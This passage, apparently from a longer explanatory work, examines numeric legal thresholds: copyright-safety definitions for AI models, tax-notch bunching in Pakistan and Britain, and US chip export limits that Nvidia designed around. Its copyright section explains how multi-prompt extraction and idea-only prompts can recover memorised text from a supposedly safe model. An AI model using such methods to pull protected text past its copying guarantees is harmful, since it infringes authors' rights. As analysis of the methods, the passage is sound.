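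Defendants could also game the definition. Chen and colleagues point out that a defendant could pick a different safe model for each prompt and each work, and that one with more resources could build better safe models and so claim a smaller *k*. This would not change the amount of copying. The claimed *k* would be hard to check, because the computation needed for an exact value grows exponentially with the length of the text.

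Cohen (2026) shows in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that near access-free models can even copy word for word, for example when given a prompt that contains only the ideas of a work and none of its protected wording. The combined model described above can fail this way. Suppose one half-model has memorised a passage and always answers a certain prompt with it, while the other has never seen the passage and gives it a probability of one in a trillion. Taking the smaller probability for each output leaves one in a trillion for the passage and zero for everything else. Rescaling then makes the passage certain, so the combined model recites it. The guarantee still holds, but with a *k* of about 40, as in the last row of the table.

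Cohen's other method uses many prompts. The limit applies to each answer separately, so a user can recover up to *k* bits of the training data with each prompt. At 10 bits per answer, 100 prompts would produce a copy of the 200-word passage above without any answer exceeding the limit.

Cohen's replacement protects "blameless" users, who do nothing themselves to cause copying. It compares the actual model with a hypothetical clean room, in which the model was trained without the work or anything derived from it. A training method is (*κ*, *β*)-clean if every user whose chance of copying in the clean room is at most *β* has a chance of at most *κ* with the actual model. For example, a developer might promise that someone with a one-in-a-million chance of copying in the clean room has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance with the actual model.

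This definition counts what the user produces after any number of prompts, which closes the second gap. Cohen proves that training with *differential privacy*, which limits the influence of any single item in the data, meets the definition if no protected expression appears in more than one item. Cohen concedes that such data is rare. The definition also leaves courts to decide what counts as substantial similarity, so its numbers measure a user's risk and not how alike two works are.

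### Training an image generator against a formula

Other researchers have put similarity itself into a formula. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *RLCP*, built theirs to mirror the two-part test that courts in the Ninth Circuit use, and then trained an image generator to score low on it. The formula adds two parts:

- *Semantic similarity* compares embeddings of the two pictures from CLIP, a model that links images with text. At an embedding distance of *d*, it equals 1 / (1 + *d*).
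- *Perceptual similarity* compares the pictures' visual features in several layers of a neural network. At a distance of *e*, it equals (1 − *e*) / (1 + *e*).

The score is a weighted sum of two parts, and identical pictures get the highest score. If *d* is 0.25 and *e* is 0.6, the two parts are 0.8 and 0.25. Equal weights then give 52.5%, while weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give 69%. Copyright law does not specify the correct weights.

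Shi and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to increase its reward. The reward grew with the two distances, and a penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour. They tested the method on more than 1,000 Van Gogh paintings, about 1,000 cartoon characters and more than 500 portraits. The quality score in the table measures how much a set of generated pictures differs from real ones, so a lower value is better.

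| Pictures | Similarity before | Similarity after | Quality score before | Quality score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh paintings | 55.24% | 28.45% | 13.4 | 18.1 |
| Cartoon characters | 70.23% | 20.76% | 15.1 | 20.8 |
| Portraits | 52.89% | 25.67% | 12.7 | 17.5 |

Shi and colleagues say the method did not compromise output quality, but the quality score got worse by more than a third in each set. For cartoon characters, a separate score for how well the pictures match their text prompts fell from 75.56% to 30.34%. The similarity score may therefore have fallen partly because the pictures no longer showed what the user had asked for.

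The large drop shows that training can move the number. It is much weaker evidence about infringement, because the same formula was used as the training reward and to measure the result. Shi and colleagues tested the formula by comparing ten paintings with one another, and found that it picked out identical pairs more clearly than either of its parts alone. That test doesn't show whether its scores match the judgments of judges or juries about pictures that are similar but not identical.

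The formula also counts material that copyright doesn't protect. Van Gogh's paintings are out of copyright because he died in 1890, and his style was never protected. A person's right over their own portrait is not a copyright. Two photographs of the same face may get a high score even if neither photographer copied the other. A cartoon character in a new pose against a new background could get a low score, although the copyright in a well-developed character covers new pictures of it.

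Chiba-Okabe and Su used a more independent test for their own method, which generates several pictures and shows the user the most generic one. They counted how often recognisable copyrighted characters appeared. When users typed in a character's name, the method produced fewer than half as many as the existing technique of rewriting the prompt. This count is still a proxy, but it is closer to what a court would look at.

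### Would a numeric safe harbour help?

The main argument for a fixed safe limit is that it would help people who can't afford a lawyer. Cohen argues that users have no feasible, general way to tell whether a particular AI output infringes, even though the law may hold them liable if it does. Elkin-Koren and colleagues, who oppose a numeric test for infringement, agree that vague standards produce inconsistent rulings and deter people from lawful uses. A large company can pay for licences and legal advice, but a small firm may avoid any use that might infringe.

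*Patton* wouldn't prevent Congress from setting such a limit, since the ruling binds judges and not legislators. The German parliament created something similar with its 15-second presumption for clips. But Congress resisted pressure to create presumptive categories of fair use when it wrote the defence into the 1976 Act.

The case against a limit is that the amount taken predicts the outcome so badly.

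| What the defendant took | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ford's memoir, for a magazine article | 0.15% | Not fair use |
| Academic book, for students at Georgia State | 5.98% | Not fair use |
| Novels by George R.R. Martin, for ChatGPT summaries | Plot, characters and themes | Plausibly similar enough to infringe |
| Millions of books, for Google's book search | Whole books | Fair use |
| Thirteen authors' books, for training Llama | Whole books | Fair use |

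A limit low enough to prohibit the Ford article would allow only about 100 words from a 100,000-word novel, too few to be of much use. A 10% limit would allow 10,000 words, which could include the ending. Neither limit would apply to the ChatGPT summaries, because their similarity doesn't come from the number of words copied.

AI developers could also adjust to a limit far more easily than a professor making photocopies. If 50 matching words were safe, a developer could train its model to change a word before reaching 51. If the limit were a similarity score, RLCP suggests that training could lower the score quickly. A limit on *k* would favour companies with the money to build better safe models, so it could hurt the small firms it was meant to help.

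These problems are much less serious if the number is used only to choose which outputs a person checks. A mistake then wastes some reviewing time, and the owner or user can still argue about the work itself. Elkin-Koren and colleagues would go a little further and give judges measurements of how original each element of a work is, but the judges would still decide the case.

Chiba-Okabe and Su identify generic pictures with a formula that measures how far a picture is, on average, from the other pictures that a generator produces for the same description. Mickey Mouse should score as highly original when the description is "a mouse", because few generated mice look like him. But the phrase "Italian plumber" seems so strongly linked to Nintendo's Mario that a generator may draw him again and again. Mario would then score as unoriginal, and a judge who trusted the score would give one of the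 best-known characters in video games very little protection.

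## Tax thresholds and the taxpayers who gather below them

Tax authorities know the exact amount each taxpayer declares, whereas no one has published counts of thesis scores or clip lengths near a legal limit. Economists who obtain tax records can count the taxpayers who declare amounts just below a threshold and estimate how many would have been there without it. The most detailed work covers Pakistan, where the income tax used to consist almost entirely of notches, and Britain, where a business must register for value-added tax (VAT) once its turnover exceeds a fixed sum.

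### Measuring the pile and the gap

To measure bunching, researchers have to estimate how many people would have declared a given income if the line hadn't existed. They exclude the income bands close to the line, fit a smooth curve, usually a polynomial, to the counts in the other bands, and extend it through the excluded bands. Kleven and Waseem adapted this method to notches in their study of Pakistan, where they measured the shortage of taxpayers above each line as well as the excess below it.

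If *c* is the actual count in a band and *ĉ* is the count the curve predicts, the pile is the sum of *c* − *ĉ* over the bands just below the line, and the gap is the sum of *ĉ* − *c* over the bands just above it.

The pile's lower edge is usually sharp and easy to see on a graph, but the gap fades out gradually, so it's harder to tell where it ends. In the final version of the study, Kleven and Waseem moved the gap's upper edge outwards in small steps, refitting the curve each time, until the gap was as large as the pile. They reasoned that everyone in the pile must have come from somewhere above the line.

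The following invented counts show how this works. The curve is flat to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Income band | Curve | Actual returns | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second below the line | 100 | 130 | +30 |
| First below the line | 100 | 280 | +180 |
| First above the line | 100 | 40 | −60 |
| Second above | 100 | 50 | −50 |
| Third above | 100 | 60 | −40 |
| Fourth above | 100 | 70 | −30 |
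| Fifth above | 100 | 80 | −20 |
| Sixth above | 100 | 90 | −10 |

The pile contains 210 more returns than the curve predicts, which is 2.1 times the curve's height. The gap also adds up to 210 missing returns, so the upper edge belongs after the sixth band.

### The range where a higher income leaves less

Between 2006 and 2009, Pakistan taxed self-employed people at a single rate on their whole income, and that rate rose with income from 0 to 25% in thirteen steps. Employees had their own schedule, with twenty steps from 0 to 20%, until the government changed it in 2008. Kleven and Waseem obtained every personal income tax return filed in those four years, about 4 million, for *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities* (2013). The fullest figures are in a chapter of Waseem's thesis, *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment*. The filers weren't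 typical of the country, since fewer than 2% of working-age Pakistanis had registered for income tax and more than 99% of filers were men.

The jumps in tax were large. A self-employed person who declared 500,000 rupees, then roughly 6,000 to 8,000 dollars, paid 10% and kept 450,000. One more rupee raised the rate to 12.5% and the tax bill by 12,500 rupees. Someone who declared 510,000 kept only 446,250, and a person had to declare 514,286 to keep 450,000 again. The incomes between 500,000 and 514,286 form the strictly dominated range at this line. Its width is the extra tax at the line divided by the share of income that people keep above it, in this case 12,500 / 0.875, or about 14,286 rupees.

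The study found self-employed people in the range, which should be empty if everyone knows the rules and can adjust their income freely. The last column of the table gives the number it found as a share of the number the smooth curve predicted.

| Line (rupees) | Extra tax at the line | Width of the dominated range | Share who stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 2,000 | 2,105 | 53% |
| 300,000 | 7,500 | 8,108 | 68% |
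| 400,000 | 10,000 | 11,111 | 71% |
| 500,000 | 12,500 | 14,286 | 51% |
| 600,000 | 15,000 | 17,647 | 86% |

Among employees, about 90% stayed.

Taxpayers still piled up below every line. For the self-employed, the pile at the four lines from 300,000 to 600,000 rupees was 1.7 to 5.5 times the height of the curve. For employees, it was 0.3 to 0.8 times the height of the curve, but their jumps in tax were also smaller. The gap for the self-employed extended 35,000 to 40,000 rupees above each line, which suggests that the most responsive people lowered their declared income by around 10%.

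Some of this bunching could reflect a habit of declaring round numbers, since about 60% of the self-employed declared an income in whole thousands and every tax line was a round number. The table and the figures on piles therefore leave out everyone who declared whole thousands. This probably understates the response, because it also drops anyone who deliberately declared exactly 500,000. In a separate analysis of all the self-employed, Kleven and Waseem compared the piles at tax lines with those at round numbers that were not tax lines, such as 250,000, and got similar results.

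### Large responses from people who hardly react to tax

The share of people who stayed in the dominated range gives an estimate of how large the pile below the line would have been if everyone had been able to respond. In the invented counts, suppose this range covers the first three bands above the line. The curve predicts 300 people there and 150 remain, so half did not respond. If they had, the pile would have been about twice as large. By this reasoning, the Pakistani piles would have been 2 to 7 times larger for the self-employed and about 10 times larger for employees.

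Kleven and Waseem then estimated how sensitive people must be to tax to produce piles of that size. Economists express this sensitivity as an *elasticity*, the percentage by which declared income rises when people keep 1% more of each additional rupee. For the self-employed at the 500,000 line, the two estimates were low, at 0.06 and 0.08. If only the rate on additional income had risen, from 10 to 12.5%, an elasticity of 0.07 would have lowered an income of 500,000 by about 1,000 rupees. With the notch, if nothing had stopped them from adjusting, people who would otherwise have declared up to about 30,500 rupees above the line would have reduced their declared income to the line.

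The notch has this effect because the whole jump in tax falls on a small amount of extra income. A person who goes from 500,000 to 520,000 rupees keeps only 5,000 of the additional 20,000, an effective tax rate of 75%. Between 500,000 and 514,286 rupees, the effective rate is more than 100%, so even someone with an elasticity of zero, who wouldn't react to a kink, is better off leaving this dominated range. Kleven and Waseem consider notches inefficient because they cause large changes in behaviour among people whom an ordinary tax rate would barely affect.

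The 2008 reform, which in effect replaced employees' notches with kinks, supports this conclusion. The only clustering left at an old notch was a small amount at 500,000 rupees, where employees still had to start filing their own returns. The new kinks produced no statistically significant clustering, even though some had very high tax rates on additional income. The little clustering that did appear was below the new lines and not on both sides, so some employees may have mistaken the kinks for notches. About 20% of those who should have used the new schedule still calculated their tax with the old one.

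### Why people stay where they lose money

At most of these lines, a self-employed person in the dominated range lost up to 2.5% of gross income by not moving below the line. Employees often couldn't move because many have contracts with fixed hours and pay. Ignorance also seems to have played a part, since some returns listed tax that didn't match the income on the same form. Among the self-employed, roughly 15 to 30% of people in dominated ranges filed such returns, compared with 5 to 10% of those just below a line.

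In the 2012 draft of the study, people who had filed before and people with the highest incomes were less likely to end up in a dominated range. Few people stayed in one for long. Of 30,120 self-employed people who filed in all four years and didn't round their incomes, 4.3% were in a dominated range in 2006, but only 0.11% were in one every year. The ranges never emptied because new people kept entering them.

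The self-employed responded more than employees mainly because they could adjust their reported income more easily, as their underlying sensitivity to tax was only somewhat higher. An employee needs the employer's agreement to earn 499,000 rupees instead of 505,000, while a shopkeeper can close early, delay a sale or write a different figure on the form.

### Earning less or declaring less

Kleven and Waseem could check employees' declared incomes against the wages their employers had reported. Bunching below the tax thresholds was about two-thirds as large in those wages as in taxable income. They concluded that about two-thirds of the response was a real change in earnings and the rest came from side income and deductions, which are easier to misstate. The same check is not possible for the self-employed, because no second report of their income exists.

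Another Pakistani threshold was based on the share of a person's income that came from self-employment. Anyone whose share was at least 50% paid the higher self-employed rates on all their income. For people with both wages and self-employment income, those rates were on average 6 percentage points higher. Many people had a share just under 50%, and the most responsive seem to have cut theirs by as much as 37 points. Some probably did so by reporting business earnings as salary, but how many can't be determined from the records. A surprising number had a share of exactly 50% and so faced the higher rates. They may have divided a rough total in two, or they may have aimed for the threshold and mistakenly thought the lower rates applied at 50%.

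Another chapter of Waseem's thesis has clearer evidence of misreporting by companies. Most Pakistani companies paid either 35% of their profit or 0.5% of their turnover, whichever was higher. The two amounts are equal when profit is 1.43% of turnover. A company with a turnover of 100 million rupees and a reported profit of 1 million would owe 350,000 rupees in profit tax, so it pays the turnover tax of 500,000 instead. Inflating its costs would save it tax only if its reported profit were above 1.43 million.

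Companies did pile up at 1.43%. The pile disappeared in 2008, when the government dropped the turnover tax, and reappeared at 2.86% in 2010, after the government had brought the tax back at twice the rate. A tax of half a percent gives companies little reason to produce less, and production cuts alone could explain the pile only with an impossibly high elasticity of 133. The chapter concludes that taxing turnover instead of profit reduced evasion by 60 to 70% of corporate income. Small companies and those selling to consumers responded most. They can misreport more easily because fewer outsiders keep records of what they buy and sell.

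### Britain's VAT threshold

British businesses must register for VAT once their annual turnover passes a threshold, which rose from £58,000 in 2004 to £90,000 by 2024. A registered business charges VAT on its sales and reclaims the VAT on its purchases. The standard rate is now 20%. VAT applies to all of a registered business's taxable sales, not just the sales above £90,000, so the threshold is a notch, a point at which the tax due jumps.

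The effect of having to register for VAT depends on a business's customers. Suppose a hair salon takes £90,000 a year and spends £12,000 on supplies, including VAT, which leaves £78,000. If it has to register and can't raise its prices, it owes a sixth of its takings in VAT, though it can reclaim £2,000 on the supplies. With the same supplies, it would need takings of £105,600 to have £78,000 left again. A designer who works only for registered companies can add 20% to every invoice, because the clients will reclaim it. With the same purchases as the salon, the designer would gain £2,000 by registering, not counting the paperwork.

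In *VAT Notches, Voluntary Registration, and Bunching* (2019), Liu, Lockwood and colleagues studied the tax records of 968,353 companies from 2004 to 2015. Turnovers clustered just below the VAT registration threshold, but on average 43% of the companies below it had registered anyway. Nearly half of the companies that were registered below the threshold in the first year were still in that position three years later, so most had probably chosen to register rather than failed to cancel.

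Bunching below the threshold was stronger among companies that sold mainly to consumers, had low purchasing costs or faced strong competition, which makes it harder to pass the tax on to customers. These features made a difference only among companies that were unlikely to register by choice, as one would expect if the companies that bunch are those that lose by registering.

British companies bunched less sharply below the VAT threshold than taxpayers did in Pakistan. This may be partly because Liu and colleagues had to take turnover from corporation tax returns, which include sales that don't count towards the threshold. They therefore regard their measure of bunching as a lower bound. The data also leave out unregistered sole traders and partnerships, which far outnumber companies.

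Figures for individual trades fit this pattern. *The VAT cliff edge* (2024) reports, from tax authority data released under freedom of information rules, that more than three times as many construction businesses were just below the limit as just above it. This ratio somewhat overstates the effect, because there would be fewer firms at higher turnovers even without a limit, but that alone is unlikely to cause a threefold drop at a single point.

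### Whether the firms stop growing

Liu and colleagues found some signs that companies under-reported sales to stay below the threshold, but they couldn't tell how much of the bunching came from under-reporting and how much from companies actually selling less. Liu, Lockwood and Tam (2024) studied company growth in *Small Firm Growth and the VAT Threshold*. The government raised the threshold every year from 2004 to 2015, the period they studied, so two companies with the same turnover in different years could be at different distances from it. This let the researchers separate the effect of being near the threshold from the effect of size.

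Turnover growth began to slow about £22,000 below the threshold. It averaged 7% a year but was up to 2 percentage points lower close to the threshold, and it did not recover after companies crossed. Growth in costs slowed too, which suggests that companies were really doing less business. A company that only hid sales would have no reason to report lower costs, because costs reduce its corporation tax. The evidence isn't conclusive, since a builder who does a job for cash may leave both the payment and the materials out of the accounts.

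Companies that eventually crossed the threshold did not slow down as they approached it. The slowdown seems to come from companies that stay below it for good, although Liu, Lockwood and Tam warn that looking only at companies that crossed selects the fastest-growing ones. An earlier version of *Small Firm Growth and the VAT Threshold* estimated the slowdown at about 1 percentage point and found none among companies that habitually registered by choice.

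A survey of more than 2,000 firms for the tax authority, which the 2024 paper cites, asked how firms stay below. Of the unregistered businesses near the line, 20% admitted to having taken some action to stay there. Among them:

- 47% had closed the business or stopped advertising.
- 21% had refused or turned down work.
- 16% had asked customers to buy the materials themselves.
- 10% had lowered their prices.
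- 10% had split the business in two.

Turning down work is a real adjustment, because the business stays small. Asking the customer to buy the bricks and splitting the business are cosmetic, since the same people do the same work but each firm records less turnover. The survey answers probably understate illegal methods, because businesses have little reason to admit to them in a survey for the tax authority.

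Pakistan provides a more direct test because it doubled its VAT threshold in 2016, from 5 million to 10 million rupees. In *Size-Based Policies and Firm Growth*, Bashir, Farooq and colleagues (2024) compared manufacturers that had always stayed below the old threshold with other manufacturers, before and after the change. The two groups had followed similar paths until then. Afterwards, the revenue of those that had stayed below the threshold rose by about 38% and their costs by about 21%, relative to the others.

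This growth was largely real. The wages these firms paid rose by about 13% and their imported materials by about 18%, and outside parties also report both figures. Sales on which customers had withheld tax rose by about 42%. Because wages rose less than sales, some of the growth could have been sales that firms had previously hidden, although a firm can also sell more without hiring in proportion.

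The study also suggests that counting firms at the threshold leaves out much of the damage. Firms clustered close to 5 million rupees, but their growth began to slow at 3 million. More than a tenth of those within 100,000 rupees of the threshold were still there five years later. Researchers in Japan and Bulgaria have found owners splitting their firms to stay small, but Bashir and colleagues ruled this out in Pakistan by linking firms to their owners.

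### Relabelled research in China

A Chinese tax break rewards companies for being above a threshold. Since 2008, companies that qualify as high-tech have paid 15% corporate income tax instead of 25%. Among other conditions, a company must spend at least 3, 4 or 6% of its sales on research, depending on its size. A company with sales of 300 million yuan needs 9 million in research spending. If it has only 8 million, it can do another million yuan of research or relabel a million of other spending as research.

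Relabelling other expenses as research is fairly easy in China, because companies there record research among their administrative expenses. Chen, Liu and colleagues looked for relabelling in tax records in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (2021). Companies clustered just above the required shares of research spending, and those that had reached them reported unusually low administrative expenses of other kinds. The researchers estimated that relabelling accounted for about 24% of reported research spending. Estimates of how much of a response to a threshold is cosmetic are rare. This one depends on a model of how companies weigh the tax saving against the risk of getting caught, so it is less certain than the clustering.

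### How far the estimates depend on the method

Any estimate beyond the raw counts depends on the smooth curve, which in turn depends on the researcher's choices. In the study of Pakistan's company tax, the pile at 1.43% was 4.44 times the height of the curve when the researchers set aside four bands on either side of the line. With one band the figure was 1.83, and with five it was 2.23. Changing the form of the polynomial moved the result between 3.92 and 6.05. The pile appears in every version, but its size is much less certain.

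Anagol and colleagues argue that the usual method also has a systematic error, because researchers who use it assume that people who respond to a line can land almost exactly on it. Income often comes in lumps, such as a contract, a shift or a new client, so someone aiming for the line may have to settle for an income some way off. Part of the pile then spreads into the bands used to fit the curve, which raises the curve and makes the pile look smaller. If the curve in the invented table rose from 100 to 110, the measured pile would shrink from 210 returns to 190.

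The paper tests the usual method on simulated data for which the true elasticity is known. The method's estimates were as much as 50% too low in some versions, and in more than 90% of the simulations its 95% confidence interval did not contain the true value. The simulated incomes were lumpy in the way the paper assumes, so the error in real data could be smaller or larger.

Their alternative adds one number to the model, the average distance between the incomes a person can choose from, and estimates it from how widely the pile spreads. For South African small businesses, it gave elasticities of 0.2 to 0.5 at the middle and upper kinks in the tax schedule, about twice those from the usual method. The criticism mostly concerns such elasticities. It doesn't cast doubt on the piles in Pakistan or Britain, which it suggests were, if anything, larger than estimated.

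The spread also shows which taxpayers can target a threshold accurately. South African businesses that paid a tax practitioner gathered more tightly around the kinks than those that didn't, although the usual method showed no significant difference in elasticity between the two groups. Many businesses stayed just below the lowest kink, where they start to owe tax, as if it were a notch. They may have wanted to avoid the trouble of making a payment, or believed that the new rate applied to their whole profit. Businesses with a practitioner were less likely to treat the kink this way.

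## Limits on chip exports to China and the chips built to fit them

Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI models, has sold one version of a chip in most of the world and another in China, made to fit American export limits. The specifications of both are public, so anyone can compare them to see how the limits changed the design, whereas economists have to estimate what taxpayers near a threshold would have declared without it. Between 2022 and 2026 the US Commerce Department revised its limits several times, partly in response to the chips Nvidia had made for China.

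These limits apply to the properties of a single chip, unlike the laws that impose duties on developers based on the total computation used to train a model. A chip over the line needs an export licence, which the department by default refused for China. The line is therefore a notch, because a chip slightly above it loses the whole Chinese market.

### Computing speed and link speed

The first limits took effect in October 2022 under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The bureau runs export controls for the Commerce Department. It wanted to keep China from using advanced chips for weapons design, military AI and surveillance. The rule used two measures:

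- *Computing speed* is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. The limit was 4,800.
- *Link speed* is the total rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, not counting memory. The limit was 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s).

A chip needed a licence only if it reached both limits.

The speed score multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each number, which makes it hard to manipulate. A chip can do more operations per second on shorter numbers, so a maker could otherwise choose the format that gave the lowest count. Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and both give a score of 4,992.

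Link speed matters because developers train large AI models on thousands of chips at once. The chips must constantly exchange results, and slow links leave them waiting for one another.

### The A800 and the H800

The A100 was over both limits. Its score of 4,992 was 4% above 4,800, and its links totaled 664 GB/s. In November 2022 Nvidia introduced the A800 for China. According to Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs*, a guide for buyers of Lenovo's servers, it differed from the A100 only in NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between chips, which ran at 400 GB/s instead of 600. With another 64 GB/s for the ordinary connection to the rest of the server, the total was 464 GB/s, 23% below the 600 GB/s limit. The A800's computing speed was still over its limit, but the rule covered only chips that exceeded both.

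Nvidia did the same with the faster H100, whose Chinese version was the H800. A second guide from Lenovo Press lists the H800 card at 400 GB/s over NVLink and 128 GB/s over the ordinary connection. The total, 528 GB/s, is 12% below the transfer-rate limit. The guide lists the card's speed as 1,513 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, but this assumes that the chip can skip many zeros. The export rule counts the speed without that shortcut, which is half as much and gives a score of 12,104, two and a half times the performance limit.

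Nvidia also cut the H800's speed on 64-bit numbers to 0.8 trillion operations per second, from the 26 trillion its datasheet lists for the H100 card. Physical simulations need 64-bit numbers, but AI training hardly uses them.

Neither chip was right at the limit. NVLink on the A100 consists of twelve connections of 50 GB/s each, so Nvidia could have kept ten and reached 564 GB/s, including 64 GB/s from PCIe. Like the South African businesses whose income came in lumps, a chip designer can't choose just any value.

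### Why officials changed the rule

Selling the A800 was legal because the 2022 rule defined restricted chips by their properties, regardless of why a maker had chosen them. Nvidia didn't hide the chip's specifications, which anyone could check against the published limit. The bureau had tried not to interfere unduly with commercial trade, so it presumably expected American companies to keep selling China chips that fell below the limit.

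But the line was only a proxy for what the Bureau of Industry and Security cared about, China's ability to train advanced AI. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the bureau said it had learned that some chips outside the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It responded to these "technical workarounds" with a new rule rather than penalties. When a commenter suggested that companies' compliance programmes made further controls unnecessary, the bureau answered that such programmes only follow the rules as written.

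Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, told a defence forum in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular line and it still enabled AI work in China, she would put it under export controls the very next day. Under that approach, companies can sell a chip that meets the published limit today but can't count on being allowed to sell it next year.

Cutting link speed might not have slowed training much. If a chip spends 80% of a training run computing and 20% exchanging data, and never does both at once, a drop from 600 to 400 GB/s makes the exchanges take one and a half times as long and the whole run 10% longer. Real runs vary, and good software can let a chip compute while it waits for data.

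The best-known evidence comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. It reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about 2.8 million chip-hours, or roughly 57 days. Its engineers had arranged the work so that most of the data exchange overlapped with computing. The report shows that a skilled team could train a strong model on chips that had met the 2022 limits, but it doesn't show how much faster the same team would have been with H100s.

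### Performance per area

The October 2023 rule removed link speed as a test for advanced chips, as the National Law Review noted. It kept computing speed under a new name, *total processing performance*, and added *performance density*, which is total processing performance divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. These measures defined two tiers for data-centre chips:

| Tier | Total processing performance | Performance density | Exports to China |
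|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | Any | Licence required, refusal presumed |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence required, refusal presumed |
| Lower | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Notice to the bureau, which had 25 days to object |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | Notice to the bureau, which had 25 days to object |

The bureau added density because a buyer could otherwise get the same computing power by ordering more, smaller chips. The fastest version of the H100 has a score of 15,832 on 814 square millimetres of silicon. If Nvidia cut that design into four smaller chips, each would score 3,958, below 4,800. But each would also have a quarter of the area, so its density would still be about 19, more than three times the limit of 5.92. Nvidia would have to cut the design into ten pieces to get each one below 1,600, where the density test no longer applies,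 and the buyer would then have to connect ten times as many chips.

The old speed limit of 4,800 was enough by itself to cover the A800 and the H800, which scored 4,992 and 12,104, though an administration official quoted by Export Compliance Daily said that the limit and the density test together would cover them. The 2022 rule had let both chips through only because their links were slow. Lenovo withdrew the A800 the day after the bureau published the new rule and the H800 five days later.

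### The H20

Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20. In *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)*, Chiao (2023) calculated that the 2,400 line equals 150 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers, and listed the H20's rumoured speed as 148 trillion. That speed would give the chip a total processing performance of 2,368, which is 1.3% below the line.

A chip with a score between 1,600 and 2,400 also had to keep its density below 3.2. The H20's die is the same size as the H100's, so its density is 2,368 divided by 814, or about 2.9. It therefore fell outside both tiers, and Nvidia could sell it to China without notifying the bureau.

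The table compares it with its predecessors. The H100 and H800 cards plug into ordinary servers, while the H100 module is the faster version for large AI systems.

| Chip | Computing speed score | NVLink speed | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 card | 12,104 | 600 GB/s | 2 TB/s |
| H800 card | 12,104 | 400 GB/s | 2 TB/s |
| H100 module | 15,832 | 900 GB/s | 3.35 TB/s |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | 4 TB/s |

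The H800 had the same computing speed as the H100 card but a third less link speed. The H20 had 85% less computing speed than the H100 module but the same link speed, because the 2023 rule no longer limited link speed. The H20 also had more *memory bandwidth*, the rate at which a chip can read from its memory, which neither rule limited.

The H20 was much weaker for training. It takes almost seven H20s to match the peak computing speed of one H100 module. In the hypothetical training run above, replacing the H100 modules with the same number of H20s would make the run about five and a half times as long.

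When a chip runs a finished model, memory speed can matter more than computing speed. A language model produces text one small piece at a time, and for each piece the chip has to read most of the model from memory. If the model takes up 70 gigabytes, an H100 module can read it about 48 times a second and an H20 about 57 times. For a single user, the H20 could therefore produce text faster than the H100, which the United States had banned from export to China. When a chip serves many users at once, each read of the model serves all of them and computing speed matters more, so the H20's advantage shrinks or disappears.

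### Did a second measure make the rule harder to design around?

The 2023 rule reduced the computing speed available to Nvidia's customers more than the 2022 rule did. Both rules used more than one measure, but they combined them differently. In 2022 a chip needed a licence only if it was over both limits, so Nvidia could choose which one to stay under, and it chose the one that reduced performance least. In 2023 a chip needed a licence if it was over either of the upper limits, so a designer had to stay under both.

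The next table applies three rules to the same chips. The middle column shows a rule the bureau never adopted, which has only a speed limit of 4,800. The last row shows the imaginary chip made from a quarter of an H100.

| Chip | October 2022 rule | Speed limit of 4,800 only | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | No licence | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | No licence | Licence | Licence |
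| H20 | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| Quarter of an H100 | No licence | No licence | Licence |

Removing the link test was enough to stop the A800 and the H800. The added density limit affected only small, fast chips, which the bureau said it was meant to catch. Under the speed limit alone, Nvidia could have offered China a chip with a score of 4,799, twice as fast as the H20.

The density test also makes the lower tier expensive to avoid. To avoid it, a chip scoring 4,799 would need a density below 1.6, which would require about 3,000 square millimetres of silicon, nearly four times as much as an H100. The rule counts all the area of the chip's advanced logic silicon, whether or not it is used, so a company could in principle get under the limit by adding idle silicon. Nvidia did something similar with the H20, which has the silicon area of an H100 and 15% of its speed.

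The second rule was harder to design around for training, because a chip that met it had to be much slower. It was no harder to design around for running models, because the bureau had not limited memory bandwidth and had dropped its limit on links between chips. A third measure would have helped only if it covered something that designers could still improve.

### The H20 needs a licence, then gets one

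In April 2025 the government told Nvidia, without first publishing new limits, that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. According to Nvidia's filing to investors, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. The 2023 rule had not limited either quantity.

About eighteen months had passed since the 2023 rule, far longer than Raimondo's "very next day". Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion for H20 stock and orders it no longer expected to use. This is a cost of designing a chip for one country's limit, because buyers elsewhere have little reason to want a deliberately slowed chip. In May Reuters reported that Nvidia was planning another chip for China, with cheaper and slower memory.

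The US government reversed its position in July 2025, when Nvidia announced that officials had assured it they would grant licences to sell the H20 in China. In August President Trump confirmed that the company would pay the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. The chip had not changed since April. Chinese officials had meanwhile begun to discourage companies from buying it.

### The limits of January 2026

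On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that the United States would also allow sales of the H200, a more powerful chip, in return for a 25% fee, according to a commentary on JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. Exporters still need a licence, but officials now decide case by case instead of presuming refusal if a chip has:

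- total processing performance below 21,000
- total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s

The H200 has the same computing speed as the H100 module, which the 2022 rule had kept out of China. The speed limit for case-by-case review is more than four times the original limit of 4,800. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes the official in charge, Jeffrey Kessler, as saying that controls should evolve with technology and that the sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Earlier revisions had tightened the limits in response to products, but this one loosened them.

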